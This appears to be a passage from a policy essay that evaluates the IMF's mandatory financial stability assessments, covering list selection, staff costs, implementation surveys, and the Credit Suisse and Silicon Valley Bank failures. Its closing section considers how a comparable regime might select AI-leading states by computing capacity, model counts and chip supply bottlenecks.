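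The method still involves judgment. Staff choose the weights, the clique size and the thresholds, and they can see which countries each choice would include. In preparing the 2021 review, they looked at how many jurisdictions various lower thresholds would add before settling on a second set. A government near the cutoff could reasonably ask why the threshold for bank claims is 0.85 percent and not 0.8 or 0.9. As with the weights of the 2010 index, the choice matters only for jurisdictions near the cutoff.

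The complaint about transparency is also strongest here. A country near the cutoff cannot check its result from the thresholds alone, because it would also need the clique size, the averages and the exact weights. Directors could ask about these at the Board's technical briefing in 2019, but researchers and the press have had less information. The rule owes its acceptance to being the same for everyone, and the IMF could let outsiders check this with very little effort by publishing the full calculation with each new list.

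### Missing data on non-banks

In 2013, the directors expected the method to need regular revision as data improved. They said better data were needed in areas including non-bank firms, clearing houses, hedge funds and unregulated parts of the financial sector.

The method covers some non-bank business. A Dutch pension fund's holdings of American bonds, for example, are part of the debt securities network, which the 2010 index had covered less well. The three networks of direct claims leave out business other than loans, bonds and shares. The American insurer AIG nearly failed in 2008 because it had sold protection against credit losses to banks in the United States and Europe. Those contracts would not have appeared in any of the three networks until AIG had to pay.

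Removing derivatives in 2021 weakened the method in one respect as well as improving it. In 2013 directors had praised the new method partly because it took account of complexity, which it did through derivatives. Staff were probably right that the derivatives figures were a biased measure of where the risk was, but they replaced them with GDP, which is not a financial measure.

The gap probably has little effect on the list, because the jurisdictions with the largest derivatives markets and hedge fund industries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, qualify easily on other grounds. It matters more for small offshore centers that host investment funds. The Cayman Islands, where a large share of the world's hedge funds have their legal home, has never been on the list. Most of the people who manage those funds work in New York and London, so an assessment of the United States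 or the United Kingdom can examine much of the activity if the regulators there have the data, though the Canadian assessment showed that they may not.

Stock returns have a different weakness. Two countries' share prices may move together because their economies rise and fall together, even if their financial sectors have few links. In 2021 IMF staff gave this as one reason for rejecting several newer measures of systemic risk that use only market prices. It also applies to the IMF's own stock-return network. Since a country needs to be in only one of the four cores to qualify, some countries may be on the list because of trade or a common business cycle.

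Including a country unnecessarily does fairly little harm. The IMF carries out one assessment that was less urgent than it seemed, and the country gets a thorough examination of its banks. Leaving out a country that could cause a crisis elsewhere would be much worse, so it makes sense to include a country on the basis of any one network.

### The effect on voluntary assessments

The strongest objection to a longer list comes from countries not on it, because every mandatory assessment uses staff who could have gone elsewhere. In 2013 the IMF reported that most directors were concerned that the new priorities had already made voluntary assessments less available. They suggested planning better, moving staff from other work or increasing the budget. A few proposed that countries assess themselves, with the IMF checking the quality.

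Mandatory assessments take much more staff time than voluntary ones. The IMF calculated that from 2009 to 2018 an assessment of one of the 29 listed jurisdictions took an average of 4.1 years of full-time work by one person, compared with 1.5 for other countries. The listed jurisdictions accounted for about 40 percent of the assessments and 70 percent of the cost. In 2018 the IMF's management limited each mandatory assessment to six person-years. *Statement by Ms. Shortino, Ms. Senich, and Mr. Westphal on FSAP Review* (2021), written on behalf of the United States, reports that the latest US assessment used the maximum, which would have been enough for four voluntary assessments of average length.

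After IMF staff controlled for the size and complexity of the financial system, being on the mandatory list made no difference to an assessment's cost, and South Africa's voluntary assessment cost more than some mandatory ones. But the mandatory rule determines how often the IMF has to pay for expensive assessments. Under the voluntary system, when a large country declined an assessment, staff had more time for other countries.

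Staff could reply that volunteers had not disappeared. According to corrected figures the IMF gave the Board, it completed 70 assessments between the 2014 review and the end of 2020, and 38 of them (54 percent) were voluntary. Staff also thought supply and demand were roughly in balance, because volunteers waited about a year on average and part of that time was needed to assemble a team and fit in with the Article IV consultation. This is decent evidence, but waiting times cover only governments that applied. Others might not have applied because they had heard that places were scarce.

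Since 2017 the IMF has also offered low and lower-middle-income members an alternative, the Financial Sector Stability Review, which donors pay for and which comes with several years of technical assistance. As of 2021, 38 countries had never volunteered for an FSAP, and 26 of them were eligible for a review. For a country with few bank supervisors, a review may well be more useful than a set of stress tests. But the IMF does not regard it as a substitute for an FSAP. The review team looks at how well the authorities can analyze risks and does not test the banks itself, and its findings do not go to the Executive Board.

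The 2021 expansion added to the pressure, though not by much. With 29 jurisdictions on a five-year cycle, the IMF had to complete an average of 5.8 mandatory assessments a year. The new list requires

32 ÷ 5 + 15 ÷ 10 = 7.9 a year,

not counting the euro area. If the IMF carries out 12 to 14 assessments a year, the number of places left for volunteers falls from between six and eight to between four and six. Much of this is only a change of label, because countries such as Indonesia used to occupy some of the voluntary places. Staff put the real extra cost at one and a half person-years annually, which is about what one average voluntary assessment takes. They planned to find it within their department's existing budget.

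Directors accepted this on the understanding that voluntary assessments would not suffer. Shortino and colleagues supported the ten-year tier and expected the IMF to keep assessing countries that asked. Trabinski and colleagues also wanted staff to keep enough resources for voluntary and early assessments.

The 2025 schedule suggests that there is less room for voluntary assessments. The IMF lists seven mandatory assessments, including the euro area's, and four voluntary ones, of Azerbaijan, Moldova, Oman and Uzbekistan. The voluntary share is therefore 36 percent, down from 54 percent in the years before the expansion. A single year can't establish a trend, and 2025 was heavy with mandatory assessments because China, India, France, Switzerland and Canada were all due. Still, the voluntary share is close to the share expected from the arithmetic.

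Around 145 members are not on the list. With five places a year, assessing each of them once would take 29 years. This is tolerable for global stability, because together they hold less than 5 percent of the world's financial assets. But it is a real loss for their citizens, since a banking crisis can ruin a small economy without harming other countries. The IMF is concentrating its effort where the rule requires, and the directors who want more for the other members are in effect asking for a larger budget or a different purpose.

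### The review due in 2026

The May 2021 decision kept the expectation of a review at least every five years, so the next one was due by 12 May 2026. It appears not to have taken place. The IMF's program page, updated on 23 July 2026, still describes assessments every five or ten years and mentions no new review or list. In late October the IMF's page on the mandatory assessments still listed the 2021 review as the latest. The 47 jurisdictions, two tiers and thresholds from 2021 therefore seem to remain in force.

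A late review breaks no rule, and listed members still have to take part. But the list cannot change until the review takes place, so a country whose importance has grown since the last one has to wait. The Board may hold a review early, for example if much better data become available, but it has never done so for this decision since adopting the network method.

The current list uses data from before the pandemic. Since then, Western governments have cut many Russian banks off from much of the international financial system, and Switzerland's two largest banks have merged. Switzerland would almost certainly still qualify, but Russia might not, at least for the five-year tier, because it has lost so many of the links that put it in the core. Its share of world output remains large, however, and with five-year averages some of the old links would have continued to count for several years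 after the sanctions began.

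## Whether the listed states took part and acted on the findings

The largest financial powers have all undergone stability assessments since 2010, though some went more than seven years without one. Most listed governments have published the results. How far they acted on the advice is less certain, because much of the evidence comes from the governments themselves, and IMF staff give a less favorable account. Before Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the IMF had criticized some of the US and Swiss rules that later proved too weak. It had not predicted either failure, and the authorities had not fixed the rules in time.

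### Participation by five large powers

All five states in the table have been on the list since 2010.

| State | Stability reports since 2010 | Next one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2010, 2015, 2020 | "Upcoming" in April 2026 |
| China | 2011, 2017 | In the IMF's 2025 round |
| India | 2013, 2017 | In the IMF's 2025 round |
| Russia | 2011, 2016 | None published |
| United Kingdom | 2011, 2016, 2022 | Due around 2027 |

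American and British assessments have mostly been on schedule, but China and India both went more than seven years without one. Both had reports in 2017, and the IMF lists their latest under 2025. This is still a large change for China, which had never completed an assessment before the rule took effect.

It is unclear whether the United States missed a deadline. Its last stability report came out in August 2020, so the five-year period ended in the summer of 2025. The Board completed its next consultation with the United States on 1 April 2026 without a stability report, and the IMF recorded that directors encouraged the government to make good use of the "upcoming FSAP". The answer depends on which consultation staff count as the first after the five-year anniversary, because the previous one was in 2024 and the schedule had slipped.

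US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the IMF of "mission creep" in April 2025, while the administration was pulling out of other international bodies. He still met the consultation team in February 2026, and the stability assessment is apparently going ahead. A skeptical government may find an examination of its banks easier to accept than advice on climate or inequality, which were among Bessent's complaints.

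### Late assessments, the pandemic and the war

Under a 2012 framework, the IMF publishes the names of members whose Article IV consultation or mandatory stability assessment is more than 18 months late. The IMF counted no stability assessments that late at the end of May 2017 (IMF, 2017) or on 31 July 2025 (IMF, 2025).

A government's absence from the list is limited evidence that its assessments were on time. An assessment due every five years can come almost six years after the last one and still be on time, and a government is listed only after another year and a half. The pandemic added a year. A government could therefore go about eight and a half years between reports without being listed, and the Chinese and Indian gaps were well under that.

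The extra year comes from a 12-month freeze that the IMF applied to several countries' delays because of COVID-19, as it explains in a version of the list from early 2026. Iran's consultation, for example, was due by 22 June 2019. By the end of July 2025 about 73 months had passed, but the IMF counted a delay of 61. The freeze was reasonable when teams could not travel and bank supervisors had an emergency to manage, but it means the published delays understate how long the IMF has gone without examining some countries.

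In July 2025, thirteen members' consultations were more than 18 months overdue. Most of these members, including Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar, were in a war or political crisis. Only one, Russia, was among the 47 jurisdictions with mandatory assessments. The IMF (2026) updated this list to 31 December 2025, adding Argentina, which is in the ten-year tier, and removing Liberia.

Russia's consultation was 39 months late by July 2025. The IMF had completed the previous one in February 2021 and expected to complete the next by 3 May 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. IMF staff classified the delay as "miscellaneous", although they have a category for political and security problems. In September 2024 the IMF planned to send a team to Moscow for the first time since the invasion. Nine European governments protested, and the IMF postponed the visit indefinitely. At that point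 the obstacle was apparently other members' objections to the IMF dealing with Russia, rather than Russia's refusal to be examined.

Russia's stability assessment also appears to have been late, but the IMF did not count it as such, and the list contains no explanation. Russia's last published report dates from 2016, so under the rule the next was due with the consultation expected by May 2022. Even with an extra year for the pandemic, it would have been 18 months late by November 2024. The IMF may have completed an assessment that Russia did not publish, or staff may calculate the deadline differently when a consultation has not taken place. The IMF's count of zero late assessments therefore does not mean that it has a recent public assessment of every listed state.

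The war interrupted the IMF's work in a different way in Belarus, which is not on the mandatory list. Staff held discussions there in December 2021 but never sent the consultation report to the Board, because the war had made the economic analysis obsolete within weeks. A stability assessment is even more likely to become outdated this way because it takes much longer to write.

### Publication

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found in 2019 that governments had allowed publication of two-thirds of the stability reports completed since 2010. The rate was 85 percent for the 29 jurisdictions then on the list and 55 percent for the others. According to the IMF, publication had become more common in every income group since the program's first decade, and press coverage had also increased.

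The mandate explains only part of the gap between 85 and 55 percent. Most listed jurisdictions are rich, already publish a lot about their banks, and have investors who would notice if a report were not published. A poor country with one weak bank has more reason to fear that publication could start a bank run.

Publishing a report also affects what assessors are willing to include. Private analysts told the evaluators that assessments could be very useful in countries where information was scarce, but were generally too infrequent and guarded to give much insight into changing market risks. The government keeps the most detailed advice in a confidential memorandum, so outsiders may be judging the assessment by its most cautious part, and they cannot check whether the private version is blunter.

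### What governments and IMF staff reported

In 2019, IMF staff surveyed participants in the assessments to prepare for the program's 2021 review. National authorities in 75 jurisdictions replied. Staff also surveyed Executive Directors' offices and the IMF's own teams, including the mission chiefs who lead the yearly consultations.

Authorities described the last assessment's recommendations as mostly implemented in 54 percent of responses, partially implemented in 43 percent and mostly not implemented in 3 percent. The share for "mostly implemented" was 30 percent in 2014. About 90 percent found the recommendations clear and candid.

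These are percentages of responses, so they don't measure how many recommendations governments carried out. An agency could truthfully answer "mostly implemented" after completing fifteen minor recommendations out of twenty and leaving undone the five that needed legislation. "Partially implemented" covers anything from one recommendation to nearly all of them. The 75 jurisdictions were also only about half of those the IMF had assessed by then, and governments that had ignored their reports had less reason to fill in a questionnaire about them.

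The mission chiefs considered roughly three-quarters of recommendations at least partially implemented, compared with 97 percent in the authorities' answers, and 10 percent of the mission chiefs chose "mostly not implemented". About 15 percent is unaccounted for, presumably because some mission chiefs did not know, which would be a little worrying, since the IMF is supposed to follow up during the consultation. IMF staff have their own reasons to present the program as a success, so their lower figure is probably nearer the truth than the authorities'.

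The survey shows no clear difference in implementation between listed jurisdictions and others, so the mandate has not produced an obvious advantage. Authorities' own replies indicate that listed jurisdictions implemented slightly fewer recommendations. But when later assessment teams checked on earlier advice, in assessments from 2014 to 2018, they found slightly lower implementation rates in the jurisdictions that were not on the list.

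The two groups differ more in their reasons for inaction. Listed jurisdictions most often said they disagreed with the advice on technical grounds. Others more often said the assessment was too recent or they lacked the capacity. The IMF names political constraints as the top reason overall, which is possible if these constraints came a close second in both groups.

Technical disagreement is a believable reason for a country with hundreds of experienced supervisors to give, but it is also easier to give than admitting that the finance ministry wants to keep control of its regulator. The Canadian authorities, for example, objected to a joint decision-making body because of the federal division of powers, and it is not obvious which box an official would tick for that.

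An assessment can still be useful when a government rejects some of the advice. In the same survey, 80 percent of authorities said that assessments contributed to debate among a country's financial agencies, and 62 percent said they contributed to debate between those agencies and the rest of government. Only 10 percent said they contributed to debate with the public. So the assessments seem to create little public pressure and to work mainly by giving one group of officials an argument to use with another.

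### The 2019 evaluation

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office spoke to officials in many of the same governments for its 2019 evaluation of financial surveillance. Most thought the assessments worthwhile, but many in listed jurisdictions felt the benefit had declined with each round. They had learned new methods from the first assessment and discovered weaknesses they did not know about. Since then they had built up their own teams, which had more time and data than the IMF, including data they could not legally share with it.

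In the evaluators' survey of directors' offices, only 22 percent of respondents from advanced economies thought that the IMF's stress tests taught their authorities about emerging risks, compared with 90 percent of those from low-income countries. In advanced economies, 44 percent considered the tests a useful check on their country's own tests. Officials who already ran stress tests every year would have preferred the IMF to review their methods and suggest different scenarios.

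IMF staff disagreed. More than 80 percent of them thought the assessments added at least something to the understanding of risks in listed jurisdictions, compared with 60 percent of all directors' offices and fewer than half of the offices from advanced economies. Staff pointed to risks that cut across several regulators' responsibilities, which each regulator tends to neglect. This is a fair point, since officials are not the best judges of what they have overlooked. But officials also argued, with good reason, that even with data on individual banks, a visiting team lacks the resources to check independently whether the banks' loans are as sound as their books suggest.

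Many officials told the evaluators that an assessment of threats to stability goes out of date within 18 to 24 months, or sooner. The IMF takes about that long to prepare one. Governments of poorer countries mostly wanted more frequent assessments, while those of the listed states were more concerned about the burden.

The IMF's follow-up on its recommendations also fades quickly. In the first yearly consultation after an assessment, IMF staff usually asked what had happened to the recommendations and published a table of the answers, but by the second year they did little of this. This is a serious weakness because the yearly consultation is the IMF's only regular chance to press a rich country on old advice. The IMF could fix it without anyone's consent.

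One exception is the IMF's report on its 2026 consultation with the United States, which still included a table on the recommendations of the last assessment, published six years earlier.

### Credit Suisse

*Switzerland* (2019), the IMF's June stability report, found that the country's financial firms were well capitalized and withstood severe shocks in stress tests. Staff were more worried about the wider economy and about unfinished reforms, because Switzerland had not fully acted on several critical recommendations from 2014. The two global banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, had shrunk after the financial crisis, but the IMF noted that they had been growing again since 2013.

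Less than four years later, on 19 March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with large emergency loans from the central bank and a state guarantee against some of the losses. Credit Suisse had lost more than $5 billion in 2021 when the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and a series of scandals had damaged its reputation. In the last three months of 2022, clients moved about 110 billion francs out of the bank.

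At the end of 2022 Credit Suisse still reported a capital ratio of about 14 percent, far above the legal minimum, so the IMF's finding on capital was not strictly wrong. But the bank failed for other reasons. A solvency test cannot detect that clients are losing faith in a bank's managers, or measure the legal trouble and misconduct that weakened Credit Suisse.

In 2014 the team had been even less able to identify weak banks. According to that year's IMF stability report, *Switzerland*, legal constraints kept the Swiss authorities from providing regulatory data on individual banks, so the stress tests could not identify outliers.

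The recommendations on institutions have remained much more relevant. In slides for the IMF on the 2019 assessment, Arda (2019) listed removing obstacles to winding up the two global banks as a priority. When the crisis came, the government chose not to use its legal procedure for winding up Credit Suisse. The IMF had also recommended stronger powers for FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor. According to Swissinfo, the head of the IMF's delegation said in 2024 that the 2019 advice was still relevant, including the proposals that FINMA should be able to fine bank executives and publish details of its enforcement actions.

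The next assessment, made after a bank had failed, reached much the same conclusion. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025), the stability report of September 2025, credits exceptional government measures with preserving stability but finds clear gaps in supervision and crisis management. In a technical note, also titled the IMF's *Switzerland* (2025), staff wrote that the failed bank's merger had undermined the credibility of the country's too-big-to-fail rules. The graded check against the Basel principles, a third document titled the IMF's *Switzerland* (2025), found that legal gaps still limited FINMA's ability to intervene early and enforce its decisions. FINMA could in theory act against individual bankers, but it needed so much evidence of personal responsibility that it rarely could.

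FINMA supported most of this. In *FSAP report 2025 by the International Monetary Fund*, it highlighted the proposals for fines, on-site reviews by FINMA itself, extra capital requirements for risky banks, and an end to the rule that an appeal suspends its orders. It noted that many of these points were already in the government's 2024 report and that of a parliamentary inquiry. UBS has fought the government's plans to tighten the rules and called the approach "extreme", according to Swissinfo.

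Six years after the IMF gave its advice, Switzerland was still debating it, and the collapse of Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, had influenced the debate more than the assessment had. The IMF was right that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, was weak, but even with more powers FINMA might have acted too late. It had opened several enforcement cases against Credit Suisse before 2023, and none of them changed the bank enough to save it.

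### Silicon Valley Bank

The IMF criticized US rules for a class of banks that Silicon Valley Bank had not yet joined. In October 2019, while the IMF was working on its assessment, US regulators relaxed the requirements for many large banks outside the very top group. The IMF published its stability report in August 2020. It recommended that regulators review the rules for these banks, in Categories III and IV, and consider applying the full liquidity coverage ratio to them, which requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to get through 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It also asked for more quantitative standards on interest rate risk, the risk that changes in rates will cause losses on the loans and bonds a bank holds.

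At the end of 2019 Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had assets of about $71 billion, too small even for Category IV, which starts at $100 billion. Its deposits, mostly from technology companies, then grew so fast that its assets passed $200 billion within two years. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid very low interest rates. When the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022, the bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about 20 percent of its price if the market rate rises to 4 percent.

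On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May.

The IMF's advice closely matches what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The relaxed rules exempted the bank from the liquidity coverage ratio. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Its managers would have had to hold more liquid assets or explain the gap to their supervisors. But no bank under the full rule holds enough liquid assets to survive a run as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's, which would have taken about 85 percent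 of its deposits in two days. The recommendation would have helped most by making the bank change course about a year earlier.

The IMF deserves limited credit for anticipating the failures of 2023. Its table of recommendations from that assessment has 25 entries covering banks, insurers, investment funds, clearing houses and money laundering, so some were likely to fit whatever went wrong next. Only four or five have much to do with the 2023 failures. The one on interest rate risk is the most impressive, because it concerned a specific weakness and the IMF made it when rates were near zero and few people were worried about a rise. The IMF advises many countries to strengthen their supervisors, so that recommendation is less impressive.

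The same table, from the 2026 consultation report, lists what the authorities had done by then. Regulators had completed some of the work, including new capital rules for securities brokers and a central record of share trades, and had tightened the rules for money market funds. Three entries record no change since the assessment, and four are blank, including three on recommendations to Congress. On interest rate risk, the only response is that the Federal Reserve is committed to tailoring its rules to each bank's size and business. The agencies "continue to evaluate" the requirements for mid-sized banks, several of which failed in 2023.

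Elsewhere in that report, IMF staff assessed the response to similar advice. In 2024, after the failures, they had recommended that all banks with at least $100 billion of assets face similar requirements and that liquidity rules account for faster withdrawals. They saw "little progress". The same difference appeared in the survey, with officials describing continuing work where staff saw almost no change.

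One regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, did extend its recovery planning guidelines to banks with at least $100 billion of assets, starting in January 2025, saying that the failures had shown the need. As in Switzerland, the crisis appears to have prompted action on a point the IMF had already raised.

No stability assessment has yet examined the American failures. In April 2026 the Board's directors asked the United States to raise the requirements for mid-sized banks and to be cautious about reducing bank capital further. Shannon Ding, the US director, replied that the reforms after 2008 had been necessary but that requirements set too high restrict lending and push business to less regulated firms. Economists also disagree on this question.

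### What would have happened without the mandate

The number of assessments in listed jurisdictions rose from fewer than two a year in fiscal year 2010 to about five in 2017, on a three-year average, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. Over the same period, the total for all countries fell from 21 to about 13. The mandate very likely explains part of this shift.

But before the IMF made the assessments mandatory, FSB members had already pledged to undergo one every five years. Those members included all of the original 25 jurisdictions except Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Sweden. Some of the other twenty would certainly have kept their pledge without the mandate, but nobody can know how many.

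Until 2021, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had pledged to undergo assessments but were not required to. By November 2018, each had completed two since fiscal year 2010. Peru was the only other unlisted jurisdiction to do so. A pledge was thus enough for these two governments, while countries with neither a pledge nor a requirement almost never kept to such a schedule. However, some countries that were not required to take part wanted more assessments than the IMF could provide, so the comparison partly reflects how the IMF allocated its staff.

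The mandate may matter more when a government loses enthusiasm for the assessments, though this effect is harder to observe. American officials told the evaluators they were quite skeptical that they would learn anything from their own assessment, but thought it was worth doing to make sure that other important countries had theirs. In 2006, governments had been waiting for one another to go first. A common rule makes it easier for each government to count on the others to take part. Without it, a skeptical administration could have quietly ended its participation by not inviting the IMF.

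There is not even a rough comparison of this kind for whether states acted on the advice. The listed jurisdictions have larger financial systems and more capable regulators than most others, which could explain any difference in implementation. It is hard to compare countries just inside the list with similar ones just outside it, because the network method produces no score that would identify those that narrowly missed inclusion, and the 2013 revision added only four countries, too few for a reliable result. The rise in reported implementation from 2014 to 2019 does not show that being listed made a difference, because many countries were tightening their rules anyway after the financial crisis.

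The record is also biased against the program because successful advice is hard to detect. If a supervisor follows a recommendation and a bank avoids trouble ten years later, there is no failure to investigate, and nobody can be sure the bank would otherwise have failed. Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank are well documented because they failed, and most cases in which an assessment may have helped are missing from the record.

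## Which states an AI assessment regime would have to list

The argument for copying the IMF regime in AI starts with which states to list. An accident or a lapse of oversight in a few AI-leading states (those that develop the most capable models or control inputs those models need) could harm people everywhere, and a published measure could identify those states impartially. Impartiality has helped the IMF a good deal, since governments have little reason to object when being listed implies nothing about how well they run their banks.

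People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control its infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Poor oversight in either country can therefore hurt people whose governments have no say in it. For example, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, tested GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). They ran it offline against recent versions of the Firefox browser, which has over 200 million users. The model used security fixes that had not yet reached those users to work out how to exploit the flaws, and it compromised six versions for about $1,000 each.

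That was a laboratory test, and AI has not yet caused a crisis comparable to the collapse of Lehman Brothers. The IMF's Board made assessments mandatory two years after a crisis had shown how a failing financial sector could harm other countries. An AI regime would have to be based on evidence of what models can do. Governments would be harder to persuade on that basis, but waiting for a disaster would hardly be better.

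### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have proposed the IMF's mandatory assessments as a model for AI, though writers on AI governance have considered many other institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals that draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's climate panel and its civil aviation agency, the physics laboratory CERN, and financial standard-setters. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the UN climate convention, the World Trade Organization and the World Bank.

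*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) comes closest. Its models include the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. These bodies monitor whether jurisdictions have adopted good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. The IMF does much the same for bank supervision, but it singles out the members whose failure would do the most damage abroad, while the other bodies monitor their members in general. That selectivity is much of the appeal of the IMF's approach for AI, where so few states matter.

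*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) takes its name from macro-prudential regulation, which deals with the financial system as a whole. It cites official policy on selecting systemically important financial firms, whereas the IMF selects states. *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2025) reports that AI governance came up repeatedly at the IMF's 2025 annual meetings, but the leaders there were discussing whether countries have the institutions to adopt AI responsibly.

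### Computing capacity and models

For AI, the closest equivalent to the size of a financial sector is a country's computing capacity, because developers need huge numbers of specialized chips to train and run advanced models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based largely on customs records, estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

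The number of models is the other obvious measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts 95 notable models in 2025. The United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. (A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so some may count twice.)

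The United States leads China on both measures, and China leads every other state on both, so they would rank first and second however a regime weighted the two measures. The IMF's 2010 ranking depended more on its weights, which helped put the United States third.

How far China trails the United States depends on the measure. China has 32 percent of the notable models and about 18 percent of the chips, but only 10 percent of the computing capacity, because many of its chips are less powerful. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest in operation or under construction. China ranks fourth by number of data centers, behind Germany and the United Kingdom as well as the United States, though Stanford HAI warns that this count ignores their size. According to Stanford HAI, the best American model was only 2.7 percent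 ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, so a regime that considered only hardware would badly underrate China.

Third place is much less certain. South Korea ranks third for notable models in 2025. But if every publicly reported model up to 2025 is counted, including minor ones, the United Kingdom is third with 229, France fourth with 141 and Canada fifth with 125, according to Stanford HAI.

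Secrecy could not keep a country off the IMF's first list, but computing capacity is easier to hide. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little data is public. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. China would be on any sensible list anyway, but a smaller state near the cutoff might stay off it by hiding some of its capacity.

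The way a regime defines computing capacity can distort its list as much as secrecy can. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with the equivalent of more than 23 million H100s. Stanford HAI estimates that the whole world had 17.1 million at the end of 2025, so Voronoi's figures probably include unbuilt sites. A regime that counted announced projects would rank the Emirates above China.

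Counting notable models has the opposite weakness of requiring judgment. Epoch AI selects them by hand, based on technical advances, historical significance or citations. That is fine for research, but a government might not accept a legal duty that depended on a private institute's opinion of one model. An official body would have to take over the count and publish its criteria.

Any such list would also go out of date quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued for five years, the quarterly additions would be about 98 times as large. The IMF let more than seven years pass between the last two reviews of its own list of jurisdictions, but an AI list would need to be recalculated every year.

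### Dependence on other states

Interconnectedness is harder to apply to AI. The IMF's network method identifies groups of countries that all have strong links with one another. French and German banks lend to each other, but in AI dependence is mostly one-way. Suppose 150 countries rely on American and Chinese models but hardly at all on one another's. If the United States and China also have a strong link, each of the 150 forms a triangle with them. All the triangles share the American-Chinese link, so the method merges them and puts all 152 countries in the core. If that link is weak, there are no triangles and the core is empty.

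A list that included every state or no state would be useless. An AI assessment regime would have to measure how much other countries depend on a state, whether or not the dependence is mutual.

An AI assessment regime could select states by their trade in AI-related goods. The Asset's *AI rewires trade* (2026) reports a study by the insurer Allianz Trade, which found that Asia leads in exports of these goods and the United States in imports. But the category is very broad, with exports of $3.8 trillion in 2025, and a measure based on exports would give too much weight to ports that goods merely pass through.

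Control of a bottleneck is a better guide to which states are indispensable. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90 percent and lists the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Two of the three leading makers of the fast memory these chips need are South Korean.

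Measuring bottlenecks brings back substitutability, the criterion the IMF dropped in 2010 partly because it made little sense for a whole financial sector. It suits AI well because no other company could quickly replace ASML or TSMC.

### A worked ranking

These figures are enough for a rough ranking. Following the IMF's rule that a jurisdiction needs to qualify on only one network, suppose that a state is listed if it passes any one of three thresholds:

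| Measure | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing capacity since 2022 | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| Notable models in 2025 | 10 | 1 |
| Share of an indispensable input | 90 percent | one third |

The thresholds are invented, but the figures below are real. A dash means that there is no separate figure.

| State | Computing capacity (percent) | Notable models | Strongest hold on an input | Listed under |
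|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 50 | Chip design, 85 percent | Both |
| China | 10 | 30 | – | Both |
| South Korea | – | 5 | Fast memory, two of three leading makers | Loose only |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | – | 1 each | – | Loose only |
| Netherlands | – | 0 | EUV machines, 100 percent | Both |
| Taiwan | – | – | Advanced chips, 90 percent | Both |

The strict list has four members. The loose list has at least nine and could have up to 15, because countries other than the United States and China share the remaining 18 percent of computing capacity, enough for six more members with 3 percent each. Probably no more than one of those would be European, since Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the continent's future, assumes that Europe as a whole has roughly 5 percent.

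Four of the nine jurisdictions, Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, are each listed because of a single model. If the loose threshold were two models a year, they would drop out unless they qualified on computing capacity. No reasonable threshold would remove the United States or China, so the method is reliable for those two, where it is least needed.

### Companies and their locations

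Frontier AI development depends more on a few companies than on countries. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 between them. South Korea ranked third among countries almost entirely because of LG, which released four. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

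A list of AI companies would help, but it would not replace a list of states, because somebody would still have to check whether each government was supervising its companies properly. In finance, the FSB identifies the most important banks, and the IMF examines the governments that supervise them. Six banks dominate Canadian banking, yet the IMF addressed its recommendations to ministries and regulators, because they make the rules.

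Location is a more awkward problem, because a company can have its headquarters in one state and its data centers in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each of 47 countries and territories takes part in, separating links through companies from activity on the territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of those involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnam has one element linked to its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link proves that the government has control.

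A third consideration is how computing capacity is used. Epoch AI notes that its smuggling estimates exclude capacity that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad, a practice American export rules generally allow. It also finds that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading developers. A state could host an enormous data center that only runs existing models for customers, and an assessment there would reveal little about how developers build new ones.

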